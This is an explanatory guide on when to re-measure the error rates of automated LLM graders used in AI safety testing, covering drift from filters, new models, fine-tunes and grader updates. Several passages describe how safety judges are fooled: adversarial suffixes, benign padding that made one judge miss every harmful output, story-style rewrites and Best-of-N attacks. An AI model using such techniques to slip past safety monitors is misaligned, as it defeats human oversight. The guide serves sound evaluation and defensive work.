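# When to re-measure the accuracy of automated graders in AI safety testing

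## What a grader's accuracy figure covers and why it goes out of date

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests whether people can get the model to produce outputs it should refuse to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. These tests yield thousands of outputs, too many for a team to read, so an automated grader checks most of them. A grader usually consists of a large language model, a prompt that states a rule, and a scoring method that turns the grader model's reply into a verdict on whether the output breaks the rule. Researchers also call this an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge".

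Automated graders are attractive because they cost less than expert human graders. In its report on autograders, RAND, an American policy research institute, describes expert human grading as slow and expensive. It also lists the weaknesses of existing language-model graders: bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

Since graders make mistakes, careful testers have people label a sample of outputs and count how often the grader gets them wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, recommends exactly this, on a representative sample. (The guidance mostly concerns tests of capability. It leaves out safeguard and red-team testing, in which people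 attack a system on purpose, and safety graders do much of their work there.)

Testers keep quoting the accuracy figure from that first count as the model, its safeguards and the grader change, and nothing in the output shows that the figure is out of date.

### From test prompts to a claim about safety

A typical safety test runs like this:

1. The testers choose a set of test prompts, many of which ask for something harmful.
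2. They send the prompts to the system under test, meaning the AI model together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its settings and its safeguards, and they collect the outputs.
3. The grader flags or passes each output.
4. The testers report the share of outputs that the grader flagged, or the same number turned round as a "harmless response rate".
5. Someone rests a claim on that rate. It may go into an audit, or into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

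Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* illustrates the fourth step by reporting an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate the company's policy. If a margin like that covers only chance variation in which prompts and outputs were sampled, adding prompts will shrink it but won't correct the grader's errors. A grader that wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless outputs could account for most of the 1.24% of outputs counted as harmful.

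*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the fifth step. The method starts by assuming that the system's true failure rate is at or above some tolerance. It certifies the system only if the grader's verdicts, adjusted for the grader's known errors, are strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. The adjustment uses the accuracy figure, so any fault in that figure carries through to the certification decision.

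### Two kinds of mistake

Testers count a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are human judgements treated by convention as the truth. People also disagree with each other about what is harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that this disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol has settled it.

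Suppose, then, that reference labels exist for 10,000 outputs, and that 100 of those are harmful outputs, meaning that they truly break the rule. An invented but plausible grader might do this:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three quantities come out of the table. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 0.98. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 1%. (Readers who go to the statistical papers should check which way round they run. Lee and colleagues count a *correct* answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity concerns good outputs. In safety testing the positive case is the harmful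 one.)

Two error rates are needed because the simpler figures mislead when harm is rare. This grader agrees with the reference labels on 97.9% of outputs, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99%, because only 1% of outputs are harmful. A flag is also weak evidence of harm by itself, since only 90 of the 288 flagged outputs (31%) are harmful. If 5% of outputs were harmful, about 70% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

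### From the flagged rate to the harm rate

Write θ for prevalence, q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity. The share of outputs that the grader flags, p, is then

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The first term is the share of all outputs that are harmful and that the grader catches. The second is the share that are harmless but that it flags by mistake. With the numbers above, these are 0.9% and 1.98%, so the grader flags 2.88% of outputs when only 1% are harmful.

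Testers see p and want θ. Solving for it gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With a flagged rate of 2.88%, a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the correction gives a true rate of 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. For the grader in the table, the raw flagged rate overstates harm when the true rate is below about 17% and understates it above that, so the correction should lower the estimate for most safety tests.

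The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is known as Youden's J. It ranges from 1 for a perfect grader to 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. The magnification is slight when J is 0.88, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.094 for one language-model judge that marked one model's biology answers. At that level, any error in the numerator grows more than tenfold.

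The correction also fails when the grader flags very few outputs. A grader with specificity 0.98 should flag about 2% of outputs even if none are harmful, so a flagged rate under 2% gives a negative harm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem for a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's specificity was 91/94, or 0.968, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. This is sensible if the negative value comes from sampling noise, but not if specificity has changed, because readers would take the zero as good news.

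Even a flagged rate of exactly zero doesn't show that problems are rare if the grader misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the problem patterns in a deployed agent's conversations, and concluded that you can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a near-zero flagged rate from such a judge. Only independent human labels could put a limit on the true rate.

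### One point of specificity

Suppose the grader has drifted since the testers measured its sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.98 some months ago. Its specificity has changed, though its sensitivity has not. Nobody has noticed, so the testers still use the old values in the correction.

| True harm rate | True specificity now | Grader flags | Stale correction reports |
|---|---|---|---|
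| 1% | 0.98 | 2.88% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.97 | 3.87% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.89% | −0.1% |
| 2% | 0.99 | 2.78% | 0.9% |

A drop of one percentage point, to 0.97, doubles the reported harm rate even though the system under test behaves exactly as before. An improvement of one point makes the estimate negative. The last row should worry an auditor most, because harm has doubled and the grader has become slightly better, yet the outdated correction gives a slightly lower rate than last time.

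Sensitivity matters far less in this calculation. If it fell by ten points, to 0.80, while specificity stayed at 0.98, the stale correction would give 0.89% when the true rate is 1%. Specificity applies to the 99% of outputs that are harmless and sensitivity only to the 1% that are harmful, so a one-point change in specificity moves the estimate 99 times as far as a one-point change in sensitivity. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same asymmetry at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. They calculate that when one item in a thousand breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

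Sensitivity still matters. A grader that misses a whole class of harmful output leaves out cases the safety test is meant to find, even if those cases have little effect on the grader's average accuracy.

### An accuracy figure belongs to a pair

The figures 0.90 and 0.98 depend on both the grader and the outputs it graded.

Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant harmful outputs and 45% of veiled ones. In the sample that people labelled, nine in ten harmful outputs were blatant, so the grader's measured sensitivity was 0.90. The developer then adds a filter that blocks most of the blatant ones, leaving harmful outputs that are half blatant and half veiled. The grader's sensitivity is now 0.70, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

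Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the new outputs, provided that the grader's chances of flagging harmful and harmless outputs each stay the same. If prevalence in the earlier example rose to 5%, the grader would flag 6.4% of outputs and the old correction would correctly return 5%. The filter violates this condition because it changes *which* harmful outputs reach the grader as well as how many. Where testers know what drives the errors, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping outputs by that factor, then measuring error rates and applying the correction separately within each group. This works only for differences that somebody thought to look for. Such differences do occur in practice, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges do worse on models other than those used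 to validate them.

So a measured sensitivity and specificity need a label that states what they were true of. The validated scope is the exact combination for which testers measured accuracy. It has five parts:

- the grader: the model and its version, its prompt, any rubric (the written criteria for each verdict), its settings, and the scoring rule with its threshold;
- the system under test: the model version, the system prompt, the generation settings, and the provider that serves the model;
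- the safeguard configuration: the filters, refusal training and instructions in force when the system produced the outputs, with their thresholds;
- the test prompts, including the attack methods and languages among them;
- the rule definition: what counts as harmful, in the words that the human labellers used.

Much of this is ordinary record-keeping. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to log the model version, provider, prompt templates, inference settings and scoring configuration, and to document whether safeguards were on. The provider is included because two providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. System prompts can also change a model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, safety instructions in the system prompt of its consumer site,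 claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with using it through the programming interface without a system prompt. A grader's accuracy on outputs from one of these setups may therefore differ from its accuracy on outputs from the other.

### Counting again, adjusting, and watching

People use "recalibrate", "revalidate" and "monitor" loosely, and the differences decide what a tester learns.

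Revalidation means comparing the grader's verdicts with reference labels again and recalculating its sensitivity and specificity. A full revalidation repeats the whole measurement, while a partial one repeats only the part that a change affects. Some of the work may use a stored labelled set, which is a collection of earlier outputs kept with their reference labels so that testers can run any grader on them again.

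Recalibration means adjusting either the grader (its threshold or its prompt) or the numbers in the correction. Whether an adjustment can help depends on what went wrong. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested harmfulness scores drawn from a model's internal state, and found that a change in the inputs could make a fixed threshold work poorly even when the scores still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones. After one such change, a threshold set using only harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful prompts in a collection of jailbreaks, while the best available threshold would have caught 25%. A new threshold can recover part of that loss. On Japanese inputs, however, the scores ranked harmless inputs above harmful ones, which no threshold can fix. Labels are needed to tell these two problems apart. Moving a threshold also changes both the false positive and false negative rates, so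 the old accuracy figure no longer applies.

Monitoring means watching for signs of change that need few labels or none, such as the flagged rate or the spread of the grader's scores. It can miss changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that detected artificially introduced shifts in 17 of 20 test conditions. But certain adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a prompt, lowered one classifier's scores to about 0.01, which made them look like the scores of safe text. The flagged rate can also be hard to interpret, as the table of drifting specificity shows. A rise from 2.88% to 3.87% would set off most alarms, but it fits a one-point loss of specificity and a doubling of real harm equally well. In the table's last row, real harm doubles but the flagged rate barely changes.

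Pinterest's system uses all three in sequence. Dobi and colleagues check the labelling model against expert labels before launch and keep sampling its decisions afterwards. When an alert fires, they rerun the model on the same items and send the most influential detections to experts. If the experts confirm that the model is at fault, the team re-measures its error rates, applies the correction and recalculates the results for the affected days.

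Safety testers who want a comparable routine need to decide which changes or signals should count as triggers that require revalidation, how much of the measurement to repeat, how many labelled outputs that will take, and how often to check when they know of no change. The answers depend on the decision at stake, because a change is material only if it is large enough to alter that decision. The one-point drop in specificity was material for a safety case with a promised harm rate under 1.5%, but not for one with a promised rate under 10%.

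## Changes to the tested model and its safeguards

Adding a filter to the tested system removes some of the outputs that the grader reads, while replacing the model changes all of them. If the grader makes unusually few or many mistakes on the outputs that disappear or change, its sensitivity, specificity or both will change.

Suppose testers go on using the old values q1 (sensitivity) and q0 (specificity) when the true values are now q1′ and q0′. Their estimate of the harm rate θ is then wrong by

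error = [θ(q1′ − q1) − (1 − θ)(q0′ − q0)] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

When harm is rare, specificity still affects the estimate more than sensitivity does. A fall in sensitivity and a rise in specificity both lower the estimate, and some changes to a system cause both at once.

### Filters

An output filter blocks model responses that look harmful. Suppose a test yields 1,000 harmful outputs, 800 blatant and 200 subtle. The grader flags 98% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 95% of the blatant outputs and 30% of the subtle ones.

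| Harmful outputs | Before the filter | Grader flags | Left after the filter | Grader flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 800 | 784 | 40 | 39.2 |
| Subtle | 200 | 120 | 140 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 904 | 180 | 123.2 |

Sensitivity fell from 0.904 (904/1,000) to about 0.68 (123.2/180) as subtle outputs rose from a fifth of the harmful outputs to more than three-quarters.

The grader's sensitivity falls because the filter and the grader catch the same harmful outputs. A filter that blocked harmful outputs at random would not change sensitivity. But if a developer used the same classifier and threshold for both, the grader would miss every harmful output that got through the filter, so its sensitivity on those outputs would be zero.

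The filter will probably change specificity too, because filters also block harmless outputs that look harmful, and graders tend to flag these by mistake. Suppose the 1,000 harmful outputs came from a test with 100,000 outputs, specificity was 0.98, and the system replaces each blocked output with a fixed notice, which counts as harmless. The true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.18%. If specificity stayed at 0.98, the old correction would give 0.135%, a quarter too low. But if the filter blocks 500 of the 1,980 harmless outputs that the grader used to flag, specificity rises to 0.985 and the old correction gives −0.45%. A tester who rounds negative values up to zero would then report no harm, even though 180 harmful outputs still reach users.

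An input filter blocks prompts before the model answers. It also changes the mix of outputs, but less predictably, because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably show how blatant the answer will be. The remaining harmful outputs will come more often from disguised prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, such attacks can make a model produce distorted text, unlike the plain harmful answers on which developers train safety graders. Graders may therefore judge these outputs less accurately, and either error rate could change.

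### Grading before or after the filter

Testers can grade the model's raw responses or only those that pass the output filter. If they grade raw responses, a new output filter doesn't change what the grader reads, so the old accuracy figure still applies. However, the resulting harm rate is for the model alone. A safety case for the deployed system needs the harm rate for the filtered outputs that users receive, and the grader's sensitivity on those outputs is 0.68.

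Testers make mistakes when they mix the two, for instance by measuring the grader's accuracy on raw responses and applying it to filtered ones. A less obvious mistake is to use the grader to score the filter. In the example, the filter blocks 820 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, or 82%. Testers who treated the grader's flags as the truth would calculate that it blocks about 781 of 904, or 86%, because the grader mostly flags outputs that the filter also catches.

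If testers kept the raw responses and their reference labels, they can re-measure the grader's accuracy for a new output filter without new labels. They run the filter over the stored responses, drop those it blocks, and recount the grader's errors on the rest. In the example, this would give the new sensitivity. The same method works for input filters if the testers also kept the prompts.

The repair would leave only about 18 outputs from a stored set with 100 harmful ones, too few for a precise figure (a later section deals with sample size). It also assumes that people keep sending the same prompts. A red team that meets a new filter will rewrite the blocked prompts, and the stored set contains no outputs from the rewritten ones. The same problem arises if the filter cuts responses off partway or makes the model try again, because the grader then reads text that nobody has labelled.

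### A new base model

Unlike a filter, which only selects among a model's outputs, a new base model changes all of them. It may word its refusals differently, format its answers differently and make different mistakes, so both of the grader's error rates can rise or fall.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. Seven language-model judges graded the same items in two versions, one written by GPT-4o and one by a Claude model. Every judge was less accurate on the Claude-written items, even though an automated check had rated the two versions equally subtle. The drop averaged 17.8 points and reached 40 points on a test of sensitivity to factual errors. Most of the comparisons used 50 items each, so the individual drops are imprecise. The study measured accuracy on factual errors and omissions, and its results may not apply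 to harmful content.

However, judges that did better than others on one model's text usually did better on the other's too. A team that changes the tested model might therefore keep its grader but still need a new accuracy figure. Rankings are less stable when the task changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

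For safety graders, the closest evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. It tested five attack methods, including undisguised harmful requests, on four open-weight models. On the undisguised requests, one judge correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect of an attack depended on the model it targeted, so testers can't measure the effects of the model and the attack separately and add them up. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For one judge on Llama-3.1-8B outputs, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks. That area is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

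The accuracy near 50% was measured on a selected set of outputs, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved labelling effort, but it also removed most of the obvious refusals, which graders rarely get wrong. The same judges would score higher on the full set of outputs from an ordinary safety test. The variation in accuracy between models and attacks does carry over to such tests, though the selection may have affected its size too.

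### Fine-tunes and edited system prompts

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the tone or layout of an answer without changing its harmful content. An edit to the system prompt can do the same. Because both changes look minor, testers may be tempted to skip revalidating the grader.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how safety judges respond to style alone. They took 100 outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels almost perfectly. Any change in a judge's verdicts therefore came from the style and not from the harm. Bulleted lists made little difference. Stories made a large one:

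| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, as a story | Specificity, original | Specificity, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

For three of the four judges, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and both changes lower an estimate that still relies on the old error rates. Suppose an operator edits the system prompt so that a chatbot answers in a narrative voice, HarmBench's judge grades the answers, and the true harm rate stays at 1%. The flagged rate would drop from 22.7% to 14.5%, which would look like a large improvement in safety, and correcting it with the old error rates would give a harm rate of about −11%. LLaMA Guard moved the other way and would have raised a false alarm. Each rate in the table is based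 on 50 outputs, so one output shifts it by two percentage points, and these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each output without removing the harmful part. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original outputs, then missed every harmful one. The researchers meant this as an attack on the judge, but fine-tuning that teaches a model to wrap its answers in long reassuring passages could produce similar text without an attacker.

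An apology alone can change a judge's verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of outputs and asked which was safer. In one test, the two outputs were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to help. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic test, they added the apology to all of one model's outputs and compared them with another model's, which raised the apologetic model's win rate by 10 points or more with five of the judges. Another judge, Command R, marked the apologies down. Larger judges weren't reliably more robust, and neither were judges that agreed more closely with people. These win rates can't be used in the correction, because a judge that picks the safer of two outputs has no sensitivity or specificity in the sense used here.

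Refusal training often teaches a model to apologise, so a fine-tune meant to improve safety might change the model's apologies more than the harmfulness of its responses. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it starts to write something unsafe, changes the text even further. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that such outputs may make judges even less accurate.

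Output length seems to bias automated graders less than people feared. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened outputs without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. *Reliability without Validity* found very little bias towards long answers in any of its 21 judges, in contrast to the large effects reported in 2023. Testers who group outputs by length before correcting for grader errors may therefore be using the wrong feature.

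An edited system prompt can also change what counts as harmful. For example, a medical service might allow answers about drug doses that a general chatbot should refuse. The old reference labels then no longer match the rule, and giving the grader the new rule may not be enough to keep it accurate. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled data in five languages and found that they mostly kept applying their default standard of safety even when instructed to apply another. A grader that does this would have lower specificity, because it would keep flagging answers that the new rule allows.

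### Tools and sampling settings

A model with tools can run code, search the web or send an email, so the harm may be in an action while the final message reads "Done". A grader that sees only the final message will miss most harm of this kind, which lowers its sensitivity. If testers give it the full log, it will also read web pages and files that the model retrieved, and it may flag harmful text that the model ignored or even warned about, which lowers its specificity. Testers can't measure the size of either drop with labels collected from conversations without tools.

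Sampling settings control how the system generates its answers. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random and produces more odd or garbled text. A lower length limit cuts answers short, perhaps before the harmful part. It is not obvious whether either change would make the grader more or less accurate.

Many tests count an attack as successful if the grader flags *any* of several outputs, so the chance of a false flag rises with the number of attempts per prompt. A grader with a specificity of 0.98 wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. If the system answers a prompt 50 times, all 50 answers are harmless and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Mistakes on answers to the same prompt are probably not independent, so the real figure will be lower, but still far above 2%. A tester who raises the number of attempts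 from 1 to 50 needs a new error rate *per prompt*, even if the error rate per output hasn't changed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt, samples many responses (up to 10,000 per prompt in this experiment) and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false flags. They advise collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

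### One set of labels, or a new set for each model

Statisticians who work on language-model graders disagree about whether testers should plan for a grader's error rates to depend on the model being graded. If they do, testers need new labels for each new model; otherwise, testers can buy labels once and reuse them for every later model.

Lee and colleagues argue for reusing human labels. Labels are expensive, so teams collect them in advance and keep them, while new test data arrive in batches with different harm rates. The paper's correction accounts for these differences as long as the grader's error rates stay the same, which Lee and colleagues consider reasonable because testers normally use the same grader and grading prompt throughout. In their simulations, the rival methods became biased when the share of good answers differed between the labelled data and the test data, but their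 method did not.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested reuse in practice at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then graded all of the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With invalid feedback as the positive case, these graders had high specificity and very low sensitivity.

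The researchers then assumed that each grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same whichever model it grades. They searched for the error rates and true quality scores that best explained all the graders' verdicts, while keeping the results close to the available human labels. Without any labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

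The six models were very similar, which weakens this evidence for reuse. People judged between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback valid for five of them, and 86.5% for the other. Guessing each model's score as the median of the other five, without grading anything, would have given an average error of 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore little evidence that error rates hold steady across models that differ more. Jain and colleagues call that assumption strong, and suggest that a grader's ability to spot bad feedback might depend on which model wrote it. An error of 1.2 points is also tolerable when 93% of outputs are good, but it would exceed the rate being measured in a safety test where 1% of outputs are harmful.

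The evidence against reuse is more direct. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions in biology and mathematics. The judge whose J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.094 on Gemma's biology answers scored 0.382 on Qwen's. For the other judge the values were 0.181 and 0.528. Gemma was in fact the better model in biology, by 4.8 percentage points. The table gives each method's estimate of its lead:

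| Biology: Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Labels for each model, PPI++ method | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared labels put the wrong model ahead by a wider margin than making no correction did. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

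PPI++, the method in the last row, is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. In a safety test, it would estimate the harm rate as

θ = Y + λ(p_all − p_lab)

Here Y is the share of harmful outputs in a labelled sample from the new model, p_lab is the share of that sample that the grader flags, and p_all is the share of all the new model's outputs that it flags. Suppose people find harm in 1.6% of the sample, and the grader flags 3.4% of the sample but only 2.9% of all outputs. Harmful outputs are probably slightly more common in the sample than among all outputs, so the method lowers the estimate slightly. The weight λ sets how much the grader's flags adjust the estimate. For a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, at a harm rate of 1%, the best weight is about 0.31, which makes the estimate in this example roughly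 1.45%. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

This formula doesn't use old error rates, so an outdated one can't bias the result. It does require a new labelled sample for every model. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling five more models takes about 200 person-hours, or 40 hours each. The method can still be inaccurate when the grader is poor. In biology, it correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead threefold.

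As a compromise, Fiedler suggests labeling some outputs from each model first and sharing labels only if J looks the same for both. This reduces the labeling saved, because the check itself requires labels from the new model. The check can also be falsely reassuring. In mathematics, the two models' J values were close enough that chance could explain the gap, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

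Another reason not to rely on J alone is that opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity cancel out in it. When Eiras and colleagues turned outputs into stories, WildGuard's J fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise. But its sensitivity fell while its specificity rose by six points, so at a true harm rate of 1%, a correction based on the old rates would have given an estimated harm rate of −6%. Testers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and pay most attention to specificity.

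Small changes in error rates can matter even for a grader with a higher J than the biology judges. The grader in the earlier drift example had a J of 0.88, and a one-point fall in specificity still doubled the reported harm rate. Sharing labels is defensible when the promised harm rate leaves room for errors of that size, or when earlier checks have shown that the grader's error rates are stable for closely related models. For a new base model or a new kind of attack, the evidence favours buying new labels.

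The case for re-measuring after the other changes rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Eiras and colleagues restyled finished outputs instead of editing a system prompt, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant pasted apologies into text instead of fine-tuning a model. None of the experiments described here compared a grader's errors before and after adding a filter or giving a model tools. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists defences among the things it did not test. Several of the safety judges in these experiments are also small models from 2023 and 2024, so newer graders may lose more or less accuracy than the figures here suggest. A developer adding a filter could supply some of the missing evidence with modest effort by labelling a sample of outputs from before and after the change.

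## Changes to the grader itself

When the grader changes, testers can revalidate it on the stored labelled set for the price of some computing time. The labels still apply because they record whether an output breaks the rule, which doesn't depend on the grader. Fiedler notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends this revalidation. A new tested model produces outputs that nobody has labelled, so testers must pay people to read some of them. The large errors that Fiedler measured came from reusing labels across different tested models.

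### When one model replaces another

Several researchers have measured how scores change when a newer model replaces an older one as grader. None of the studies below used a grader of harmful outputs, so they show what kinds of change to expect but can't provide error rates for a safety test.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

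| Old grader | New grader | Average change in the essays' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. A school that switched to each new Sonnet version would have seen the same essays gain 45 points and then lose 133. The grader's agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs.

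When a grader model is updated, its average score can hide most of the change in how it grades. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals much lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so the two averages were close. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

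If a change to the grader raises or lowers all scores together, testers can move the threshold to recover the old verdicts. If the change reorders the outputs, no threshold will recover them, and testers must grade the old outputs again with the new grader before comparing results. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, it is unusable. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grader calls, on items of known quality, to find out which of these has happened. They settled the check's cutoffs after seeing part of their data, but the check also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

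### Why a better grader still needs a new accuracy figure

Newer and larger models aren't reliably better graders, so the old accuracy figure isn't a safe minimum for a more capable replacement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series on four labelled datasets and found no reliable gain from any release to the next. On one of those datasets, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters was right 77% of the time, compared with 78% for one with 1.7 billion.

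A new grader can make fewer mistakes overall but more of the mistakes that matter. Suppose a stored set has 100 harmful outputs, 10 of them about chemical weapons. The old grader misses 10 of the 100, including one about chemical weapons. The new grader misses only six, but all six are about chemical weapons. Overall sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.94, but sensitivity on chemical weapons falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Zhang and Yang's results show that better graders can disagree substantially with their predecessors. The new Qwen and Gemma versions both separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than the old versions, yet more than a third of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of that turnover was noise, but it exceeded the turnover from rerunning a single version by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

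Results from before and after a grader change also can't be compared directly. If testers replace the grader from the earlier examples, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, with one that has 0.94 and 0.99, the flagged rate drops from 2.88% to 1.93% even if the true harm rate stays at 1%. The system then looks a third safer than before. Correcting the new flagged rate with the old grader's error rates gives −0.08%, while using the new grader's own error rates gives the true 1%. Testers can get those error rates from labels they already have, so the check takes little extra work.

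### Silent updates, retirement and pinned versions

Testers can recheck a grader after an update only if they know the update happened. Many graders run on a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model without announcing it. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered some of the same questions quite differently in June than they had in March.

The usual defence is to pin a version, which means requesting one dated release of a model instead of whatever the provider currently serves under a general name. Pinning prevents an ordinary upgrade from changing the grader in the middle of a test. It has limits, though:

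- Some version names aren't real pins. Sunkavalli found that several providers' model names were aliases, which the provider can point at a different model.
- The provider can change the software that serves the model even if the model stays the same. Zhang and Yang therefore treat their results from pinned commercial models as less certain than those from models whose weights they held themselves.
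- Providers retire models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, and so never obtained its English scores.
- A pinned grader can still become less accurate as its inputs change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader's loss of agreement with people when users, policies or cases change.

A team that runs an open-weight grader on its own machines controls the software, and no provider can retire the model. The grader will still have to grade new kinds of output, though.

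When a provider announces that it will retire the model behind a grader, testers should run both the old and new graders on the stored set and on a batch of current outputs while both still work. They should also save the old grader's full replies, because nobody can produce them after the retirement. High agreement between the two graders doesn't show that the new one is accurate, since both may miss the same harmful outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise warns that agreement among model judges doesn't replace a comparison with human judgement.

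### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

If the reported scores suddenly move and no change is on record, either the system under test or the grader may be responsible. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell them apart. It relies on a fixed set of human-labelled items, which a change in the tested system can't affect. The method works like this:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, and so does the grader. The average gap between the grader's scores and the human scores becomes the baseline.
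2. During monitoring, the current grader re-scores one randomly chosen item from the fixed set for every five new outputs.
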